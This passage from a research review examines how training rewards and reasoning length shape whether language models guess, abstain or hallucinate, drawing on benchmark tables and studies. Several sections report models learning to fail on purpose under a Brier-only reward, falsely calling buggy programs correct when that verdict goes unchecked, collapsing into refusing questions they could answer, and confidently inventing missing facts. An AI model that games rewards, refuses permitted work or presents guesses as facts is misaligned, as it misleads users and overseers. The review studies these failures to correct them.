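| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer (L = 1), but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers per hundred questions and about 20 more wrong ones. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, Fable 5.1 wins by 20 points. If a wrong answer does a user three times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 3), Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Argon scores 48 − 3 × 2 = 42.

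These results rule out the strong claim that a highly capable model must guess. Carbon led the company's overall ranking of models when it came out, and it gave a wrong answer to about one question in twenty. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that rewarding only correct answers pushes a model towards guessing, because a developer can counteract that push.

The rates fell and then rose again. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 86% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for Argon. On v1.1, the rates then rose in both families, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon.

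Guessing less can be worthwhile or not, as Google's models illustrate. From Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, the share of right answers fell by 5 points and the share of wrong answers fell by about 15. If the two models had the same knowledge, Argon gave up one right answer for about every three errors it avoided, which is worthwhile even when L is only 1. Carbon's share of right answers was 10 points higher than Argon's, while its share of wrong answers was only about 2.5 points higher. Either Carbon has more knowledge, or Argon abstained on many questions it would have answered correctly.

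Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, even though it did no better than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic reports this result and attributes it to overconfidence. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2% of the questions. (The 10% for Fable 5.1 in the table also includes partly correct answers.)

Artificial Analysis also penalizes errors in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. In the version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. If a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate H, one more guess raises its index only when the chance of being right is above 1/(2(1 − A) + (1 − H)). That threshold is about 58% for Carbon and about 84% for Opus 5.5. A developer who wants to rank higher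 therefore has a reason to discourage wild guesses on this test. But most of the index still comes from tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HLE-Diamond, which don't penalize failed attempts.

None of these comparisons shows why the models differ. A wrong answer is not always a guess, since a model may have learned something false and have no sign that it is wrong. The rate also depends on how much a model knows, because the questions a knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are the hardest ones. Google's models ran at "high" reasoning effort and the others at "max". The companies' models also differ in size, training data and every stage of training, any of which might change how often a model abstains. A low rate for Argon could come from a reward that gives credit for abstaining, from extra examples of "I don't know", or from a late stage of training unrelated to reasoning.

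Changing the test questions can also change the figures. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. The new version dropped the easiest questions and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. A faulty question can turn a sound answer into an error, which would inflate the rate most for a model that makes few real errors, though Artificial Analysis does not give this as the reason. A developer would have to train the same large model twice, changing only what the training rewards, to find out whether the reward is responsible.

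## Rewards that pay for not answering

The usual outcome reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A three-valued reward separates them by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative score, often −1, for a wrong answer. The group of eight responses from the previous section had one right guess, five wrong guesses and two abstentions, so its average score is now (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. Each abstention has an advantage of +0.5, the right guess has +1.5 and each wrong guess has −0.5. The six guesses have an average advantage of about −0.17, so the update makes abstaining more likely and guessing less likely.

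The outcome depends on how often the guesses succeed. If three of the six had been right, the group average would have been 0 and the abstentions would have had no advantage. With four right, guessing would have earned more on average than abstaining. This matches Chow's threshold, which is one half when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

Even a small reward for abstaining can change a model's behaviour. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 0 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a refusal, so guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 10%. In the group of eight, guesses still do slightly better than refusals. But when every guess is wrong, only the refusals have positive advantages, whereas under the usual reward such a group has no effect. After training, Qwen3-4B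 answered 28.9% of TriviaQA questions wrongly, down from 65.9%, and 45.4% correctly, up from 33.7%. The training also covered long answers and unanswerable mathematics, so the reward for refusing may not explain the whole change. Another model, MiMo-7B, learned to refuse faster than it learned to answer correctly. Its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy barely changed until later.

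### A neutral score for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the three-valued reward on two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows Llama's results with documents, averaged over the four sets.

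| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-valued reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the two-valued reward. That is an improvement for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least a third as bad as a right answer is good.

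Changing the score for abstaining moves the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the threshold is 25% when "I don't know" scores −0.5, 50% when it scores 0, and 75% when it scores +0.5. With these three scores, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions and answered 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5% correctly. Raising the score made the model abstain more, but it lost many right answers only at +0.5.

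The trained Llama rarely abstained on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. Wei and colleagues also trained a version by imitation, labelling a question "I don't know" if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. That version abstained on 91.3% of the word problems.

### Putting the stakes in the prompt

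A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, so a deployer who needs 90% reliability would have to train another model. Instead, He and colleagues put an accuracy target in the prompt and varied the penalty with it, and their small model learned to abstain more as the target rose. The penalty follows Kalai and colleagues' formula, which gives 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. Wu and colleagues had earlier used the same penalty, but their models behaved almost identically at every target.

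He and colleagues traced that failure to a routine training step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose four responses abstain, scoring 0, and four are wrong. At a target of 50%, the wrong answers score −1, the average is −0.5 and each wrong answer is 0.5 below it. At 90%, the wrong answers score −9, the average is −4.5 and each is 4.5 below it. But the standard deviation is also 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so after the division every wrong answer has an advantage of −1 in both. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

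Unscaled penalties of 9 dominated training and made it unstable, so the researchers multiplied all the scores for a given target by a factor that shrinks as the target rises. At a 90% target, a right answer is then worth 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged. They phased the factor in during training because using it in full from the start left the model unable to tell the targets apart.

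This training did not reduce the ability of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the prompt set the target accuracy at zero, meaning the model should always answer, it got 64.1% right across eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for the same model trained with the ordinary reward. Over all questions combined, its accuracy was on average only 0.1 points below the stated target.

It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions of which it could answer only 8.3%. Its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 points on average, so a user who asked for 90% accuracy on obscure facts would get far less. A model that was always wrong would fall short by 45 points, and abstaining on every question would have earned a better score.

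### Collapse into refusing everything

Training with an error penalty can also make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy half and abstain on the rest, which averages about 0.23 points per question. Answering everything averages about −1.5, and refusing everything scores 0.

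Che and colleagues show that training can take a model from answering everything to refusing everything, and that the model then stays there. If training could adjust the readiness to answer separately for each question, the model would settle close to Chow's rule. But a model uses the same parameters for all its questions, so heavy penalties on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

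The easy questions should then pull the model back toward answering, because answering them earns more reward than abstaining. The strength of that pull is P(1 − P) times the gain from answering, where P is the probability that the model answers. The same factor that slowed the loss of abstention in the previous section now slows the return to answering. At P = 50%, the pull on an easy question is 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11. At P = 0.001%, it is about 0.000005, because the model almost never produces an answer for training to reinforce.

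Developers often add a second term that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour, usually measured by KL divergence. The penalty's pull back towards that behaviour is P(1 − P) times the distance the model has moved on a logarithmic scale, times a strength setting typically between 0.001 and 0.05. When P falls from 88% to 0.001%, the distance grows to about 13.5, but P(1 − P) shrinks from 0.11 to 0.00001. The penalty's pull and the reward's pull therefore both shrink almost to zero.

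The usual KL term fails here because it weights each response by how often the current model gives it, so answers the model has stopped giving add nothing to the penalty. For a model that began by answering 88% of the time, the unscaled penalty for refusing everything is only about 2.1. At a strength of 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points, far less than the roughly 1.3 points the model gains by no longer answering. The reverse KL term, which weights responses by how often the original model gave them, would grow without limit as the model approached total refusal. Che and colleagues prove that it would keep the answering rate above a floor.

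They then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer one of them fell from 100% to below 1%. In a control run that differed only in removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed run, they measured zero pull from the reward and almost zero restoring pull.

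One run of the 7B model also collapsed by step 10, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. A developer with a normal training budget would have stopped the run long before it recovered.

The experiment made collapse easier in one respect, because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with the first piece of text it produced. Refusals in free wording remain untested. TruthRL also shows that a model can avoid collapse even if answering loses points on average before training. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 30.6% of the CRAG test questions right and 48.1% wrong before training, and 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong afterward. TruthRL's penalty of 1 is much milder than 4.5, and Che and colleagues suggest that curated training data or retrieved documents may also have kept the average score from being negative.

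Dividing by the spread has a separate effect once answers are rare. Suppose seven of the eight responses abstain and one answers. After the division, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The update therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. With a penalty of 4.5, an answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.65 points on average, so training should discourage it, but the division makes training encourage it. At a penalty of 1, as in TruthRL, the intended threshold is already one half, so this distortion disappears.

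### Answering every time and reporting a confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports how confident it is. Training scores the report, and a rule applied after training hides any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Since the model always produces a report, there is always something to score, and the factor that shrinks to zero no longer multiplies the whole signal. A deployer can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

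The scoring rule for stated confidence has to give the best average score for honest reports. Such a rule is called proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the true chance of being right is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting either 90% or 50%.

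When a proper scoring rule is the only reward, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score, if the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt with 30% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has none. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Brier score alone on mathematics and reading questions, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all of them.

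Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. If the penalty on the report is doubled, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half, and the model again does better by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues saw this on reading questions with some of the source passages removed. With the doubled penalty, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easiest, against 21.0% and 62.7% for training on correctness alone. With the single penalty, accuracy was about the same as for correctness alone. Che and colleagues recommend making the point for a right answer worth more than the penalty, because at equal weights the incentive to improve fades on questions the model almost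 never gets right.

Tan and colleagues also prove that safe schemes of this kind amount to averaging the confidence-target reward over every possible target. A model that reports 80% is in effect answering at all targets below 80% and abstaining at all targets above it. Training on reported confidence therefore creates the same incentive as training on stated targets.

Both methods have worked in small models. With the report-based reward, Che and colleagues raised the accuracy of the 1.5B model from 43% to 69% on the same kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model to state it. Tan and colleagues did train stated confidence, and the accuracy held up in most of their tests.

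He and colleagues compared their method, which uses stated accuracy targets, with a method by Damani and colleagues that uses confidence reports. At 4B, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 1.3 points with stated targets and 9 points with reports, but reports scored slightly higher (0.235 against 0.214) on a measure that rewards right answers and penalises errors. At 30B, stated targets did better on both measures. The reports came only in steps of ten percentage points, so a deployer could not separate an 82% answer from an 88% one. He and colleagues' model abstained directly and did not collapse, so reports can guard against collapse but are not required to prevent it.

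### When the response nobody checks pays better

"I don't know" is one example of a response that earns a fixed score without being checked. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the general case. Suppose a model has to say whether a program contains a bug. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a computer can check. If it wrongly says "correct", the error goes undetected when the tests miss the bug. Let b be the reward for the unchecked verdict, r the reward for an attempt that passes the check, and p the share of attempts that pass. An attempt earns p × r on average, so training should favour honest attempts when pr/b is above 1 and the unchecked verdict when it is below 1.

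With p = 0.7 and r = 1, an attempt to find a bug has an expected reward of 0.7. If the reward b for answering "correct" is 0.5, then pr/b = 1.4 and the model should learn to look for bugs. If b is 0.8, then pr/b is about 0.88 and the model learns to call buggy programs correct. For example, if eight responses to a buggy program are split evenly between the two choices, the average reward is 0.75. The four "correct" answers each have an advantage of +0.05, and the four attempts have an average advantage of −0.05.

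For abstention, the unchecked response is "I don't know" and the attempt is an answer. The three-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. Adding L to each score leaves the comparisons unchanged and makes the scores 1 + L, L and 0. So r is 1 + L, b is L and p is the model's accuracy when it answers. The ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above L/(1 + L), which is Chow's threshold again. When the ratio is below 1, answering everything loses points, which is the condition for the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

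Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 70.1% of problems correctly, so the ratio reaches 1 at a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9 (a ratio of 0.78), the model ended both runs falsely claiming ignorance on nearly every problem. At a penalty of about 3 (a ratio of 0.94), it kept answering in the only run. Across seven conditions, which also included logic problems and two code models, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed in this way.

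Runs with a ratio slightly below 1 can survive because p changes during training. On logic problems at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85% as the model's rate of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 87%. Four comparison runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so improving earned nothing. All four collapsed. Survival therefore depends on whether attempts improve before the model stops making them. Wang and colleagues found that models learn to refuse quickly but become accurate slowly, which suggests that abstention has an early advantage.

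Training at a ratio above 1 can start badly because "correct" is the right verdict on correct programs, and learning to give it there makes a model more likely to give it on buggy programs too. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models' honest verdicts fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Rewarding bug reports too heavily causes the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. Neither effect could appear in the GSM8K test, because every problem in it has an answer. Adding unanswerable problems, the fix tested in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, would introduce questions on which "I don't know" is right, but training on them could also make a model abstain on problems it can solve.

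Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high reward for attempts and cutting it once the model has improved. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where models trained from scratch fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for errors and increase it later, which they did not try. Their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they ran many of the conditions only once.

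### Better judgement or more caution

A model that abstains more often will make fewer errors even if it chooses which questions to skip at random. It is more useful for a model to discriminate, abstaining mainly where its answer would have been wrong. The results in TruthRL pass a simple test of discrimination. The Llama model trained with the three-valued reward gave 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the one trained with the two-valued reward, and 8 fewer right ones. If the two-valued model had abstained at random until it avoided as many wrong answers, it would have lost about 32 right ones.

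Some of that ability existed before training. Wei and colleagues found that the untrained Llama made fewer errors and abstained more when they took the majority answer from several attempts. A comparison by He and colleagues also suggests this. Their two 30B models, one trained on stated targets and the other on confidence reports, made about the same number of errors when they answered the same share of questions, although the model trained on targets could be made to answer fewer.

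In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct directly to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, using a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, "I don't know" lost a point, while a wrong answer scored 0. The last column of the table shows a standard measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of question, calculated from the published rates. It is 0 for a model that says "I don't know" equally often to both, and it should stay the same if a model merely becomes more cautious overall.

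| Model | "I don't know" when unanswerable | "I don't know" when answerable | Accuracy when answerable | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.4 |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 1.0 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for wrong abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% | 1.4 |

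Training made the model much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but examples in the prompt achieved most of the same gain without training. The untrained model may mostly have lacked the habit of using the required "I don't know" format. Removing the penalty for wrong abstention made the model say "I don't know" more often to both kinds of question without changing how well it separated them, so the penalty affects only how often the model abstains. Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but was no better at separating the two kinds.

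Abstain-R1 is more accurate than its starting model, but training on unanswerable questions made the gain smaller. When Liang and colleagues left those questions out of training, accuracy on answerable ones was 67.5%, ten points higher than Abstain-R1's. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

A separate team, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), tested Abstain-R1 on a different kind of question in *DECLINECRAFT*. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave the models passages from an older copy of its wiki. The answers to 300 of the questions were on pages created later, so a model relying on the old copy should admit that it doesn't know. One question is about how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

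Thakur and colleagues compared three models tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, with the models they were tuned from. Tuning made the models admit ignorance on more of the unanswerable questions but attempt fewer of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B went furthest, admitting ignorance on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The tuned models abstained on questions that other models answered correctly. On a plot of the two rates, the tuned models matched or came close to the best trade-off among 27 untuned models but did not beat it.

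This is good evidence that tuning mostly made the models more cautious, although the benchmark covers one game and only three small tuned models. The evidence would be stronger if each starting model had also been tested at several levels of caution, for example with prompts that asked it to abstain more readily. If a starting model attempted as few questions as its tuned version and admitted ignorance as often on the unanswerable ones, that would show that tuning had not improved its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

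## Whether longer reasoning makes a model more aware of its limits

Changing the reward changes what a model does when it is unsure, and longer reasoning might also change how well it can tell that it is unsure. A model that tries alternatives and checks its work may judge more accurately how reliable its answer is. But the extra text may instead mostly supply reasons for an answer that the model should have withheld.

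The two camps often measure different things. Suppose that, after brief reasoning, a model answers 50 of 100 factual questions, gets 40 right and states 80% confidence in each answer. After long reasoning it answers 90, gets 45 right and states 50% confidence in each. The model is perfectly calibrated both times, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Longer reasoning gives it five more right answers but raises its wrong answers from 10 to 45. A researcher who measured only calibration would report no change, one who measured only recall would report an improvement, and one who measured abstention would report that the model declined to answer 10 questions instead of 50.

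### Confidence that improves during the reasoning

The best evidence that longer reasoning makes a model more aware of its limits concerns calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six sets and rated its confidence on a ten-band scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error, but with one of them left out, the reasoning model still did better in 27 of 30 comparisons.

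Reasoning models could look better calibrated just because they are right more often. The trivia questions are the most useful test because the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right on 72% of TriviaQA questions but put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen, the reasoning model made from the same base, was right on 73% and spread its confidence more widely. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 4.2 points, compared with 12.9 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

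Yoon and colleagues then cut off each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they saw more of the chain, while their accuracy barely changed. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and the calibration of some got worse.

To find out which part of the chain mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning with certain features removed, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen again for its answer and confidence. The table shows the results on TriviaQA. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 50% confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

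| Chain of thought | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 78% |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 points | 84% |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 73% |
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 69% |

Removing the alternative answers and backtracking made calibration about as bad as removing the whole chain of reasoning, although the model was right just as often. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Passages where the model reflected explicitly on its own confidence made little difference. Considering alternative answers therefore seems to be the useful part. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA, for example, fell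 from 15.0 to 2.9 points.

These results don't show that the models abstain better, because the models had to answer every question. R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence was rarely below 55%, so a deployer who withheld answers with confidence below 50% would withhold very few. On a harder set, where it answered 49% of questions correctly, its calibration error was 19.5 points.

### More effort and more confidence in wrong answers

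Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 typically stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. They also varied the reasoning effort of two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which contains obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose by much more.

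Even the GPQA result is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because calibration can improve when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. A model that claims 90% confidence on everything has a calibration error of 30 points if it is right 60% of the time, and 20 points if it is right 70% of the time. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points but calibration error fell by only 5.5. If the two models were overconfident throughout, their confidence also rose by about 5 points.

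Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude from low to high effort.

These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who compared exploratory reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared longer exploratory reasoning with shorter. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of the reasoning chain, calibration did not reliably improve further.

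*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found, in tests that included four reasoning models, that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that reasoning that settles on one answer will raise stated confidence even if the answer is wrong.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. This made DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA. A neutral request to reconsider could increase overconfidence, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident even when told to look for flaws. The proportion of its answers in the 90–95% confidence band nearly doubled.

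### More attempts at factual questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently, and it often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

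Both the increases and the decreases in errors came mostly from changes in whether the model answered. At the lower effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined 95.0% of the SimpleQA questions that it got wrong only at the higher effort. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning for longer, 93.1% became abstentions and only 6.9% became right answers. Grok-3 mini's change is still an improvement for users.

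Longer reasoning can turn an abstention into an error. When asked when a researcher received an honour from AAAI, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at low effort and abstained. At high effort it wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, became "fairly sure", and answered incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias.

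They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The chains were more than eight times as long at high effort, so the model probably wrote more before reaching that answer. It also wrote much more afterward, repeating the same wrong answer with invented details.

Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the same Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning corrected 11.74% of all the 8B model's answers and made 7.50% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of about 4 points. The newly wrong answers were one in seven of those the model had got right without reasoning. The pattern held from 1.7B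 to 32B. Some of these reversals may be chance, because a model that samples its answers can also give different answers in two runs without reasoning. But the reasoning behind the newly wrong answers often contained phrases such as "Wait, no, maybe that's not right", so second-guessing caused at least some of the errors.

Their remedy puts answers written with and without reasoning in the same training group, so that training compares the two. It made the models more reliable on factual questions and preserved their mathematical ability. However, every response except a correct answer gets a reward of −1, including "I don't know", so the models still have an incentive to guess.

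Newer benchmarks give conflicting results on whether reasoning models invent more than ordinary ones. Reasoning models invented more in *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle things that don't exist, and less in *HalluHard* (2026), which uses long conversations on subjects such as legal cases. Both found that raising a reasoning model's effort has no consistent effect on how much it invents. In *HalluHard*, models with stronger reasoning also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more claims to get wrong.

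### Noticing a gap and assuming it away

Unanswerable questions separate a model's awareness of a gap from its response to it more cleanly than obscure facts do, because the gap is visible in the question. Here is a school-level problem with one number deleted: "A bakery sells loaves at €4 and cakes at €12. On Saturday it sold 30 loaves and some cakes. How much money did it take?" In the original, the bakery sold 10 cakes. Without that number, the best possible reply is to give the total as €120 plus €12 per cake and ask how many cakes were sold.

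A reasoning model that fails on such a problem might first work out that the loaves brought in 30 × 4 = €120, then write that the number of cakes is missing. It rereads the problem and doesn't find the number. It suggests that 10 would be typical, adds 10 × 12 = €120, and gets €240. It checks the result by working backwards (240 − 120 = 120, and 120 ÷ 12 = 10) and gets the 10 it assumed. It answers €240 without mentioning the assumption.

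The check was bound to succeed. With 7 cakes, the total would have been €204, and working backwards from that would have given 7. This kind of check tests the arithmetic but not the invented number. It still looks like confirmation, and a longer chain of reasoning has room for more such checks.

Tsvilodub and colleagues saw reasoning models fill gaps with assumptions, for instance by supposing "a common number" of students on a campus and using it in a calculation. In the examples in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), ordinary models quickly noticed the missing information and asked for it, while reasoning models wrote at great length and then answered from an assumption. In about 20% of the failures in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), the model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it should ask for information but answered anyway.

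In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues used 20 datasets to compare two reasoning models, s1.1 32B and a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. When the researchers let a second model read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of doubt, but it also counted more answers to answerable questions as abstentions. Expressions of doubt in the reasoning are therefore not a reliable sign by themselves that a model should abstain.

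A reasoning model differs from its parent in training as well as in the length of its reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. To isolate length, Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat on one set and fell on another. The distilled model behaved similarly, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Part of the harm to abstention therefore comes from training. In the Tülu 3 family, whose developers published a version after each training stage, abstention fell at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

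The effect of reasoning effort also varies among newer models. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about videos, reasoning raised the rate of correct abstention by 4–13 points in one model and lowered it in a Qwen model. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gave models long records of work at a computer terminal and asked questions that the records could not always answer. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave a definite answer to 23.1% of the questions for which "cannot determine" was right. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on every type of question. On the questions that could not be answered, GPT-5.5 did best at high effort, but did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning. There were only about a hundred such questions, so a few answers could produce some of this variation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

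General ability doesn't ensure that a model abstains when a question lacks necessary information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of underspecified ones. Further reinforcement learning made a model notice missing information and abstain more often, but it still noticed more often than it abstained.

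### People and models on the same questions

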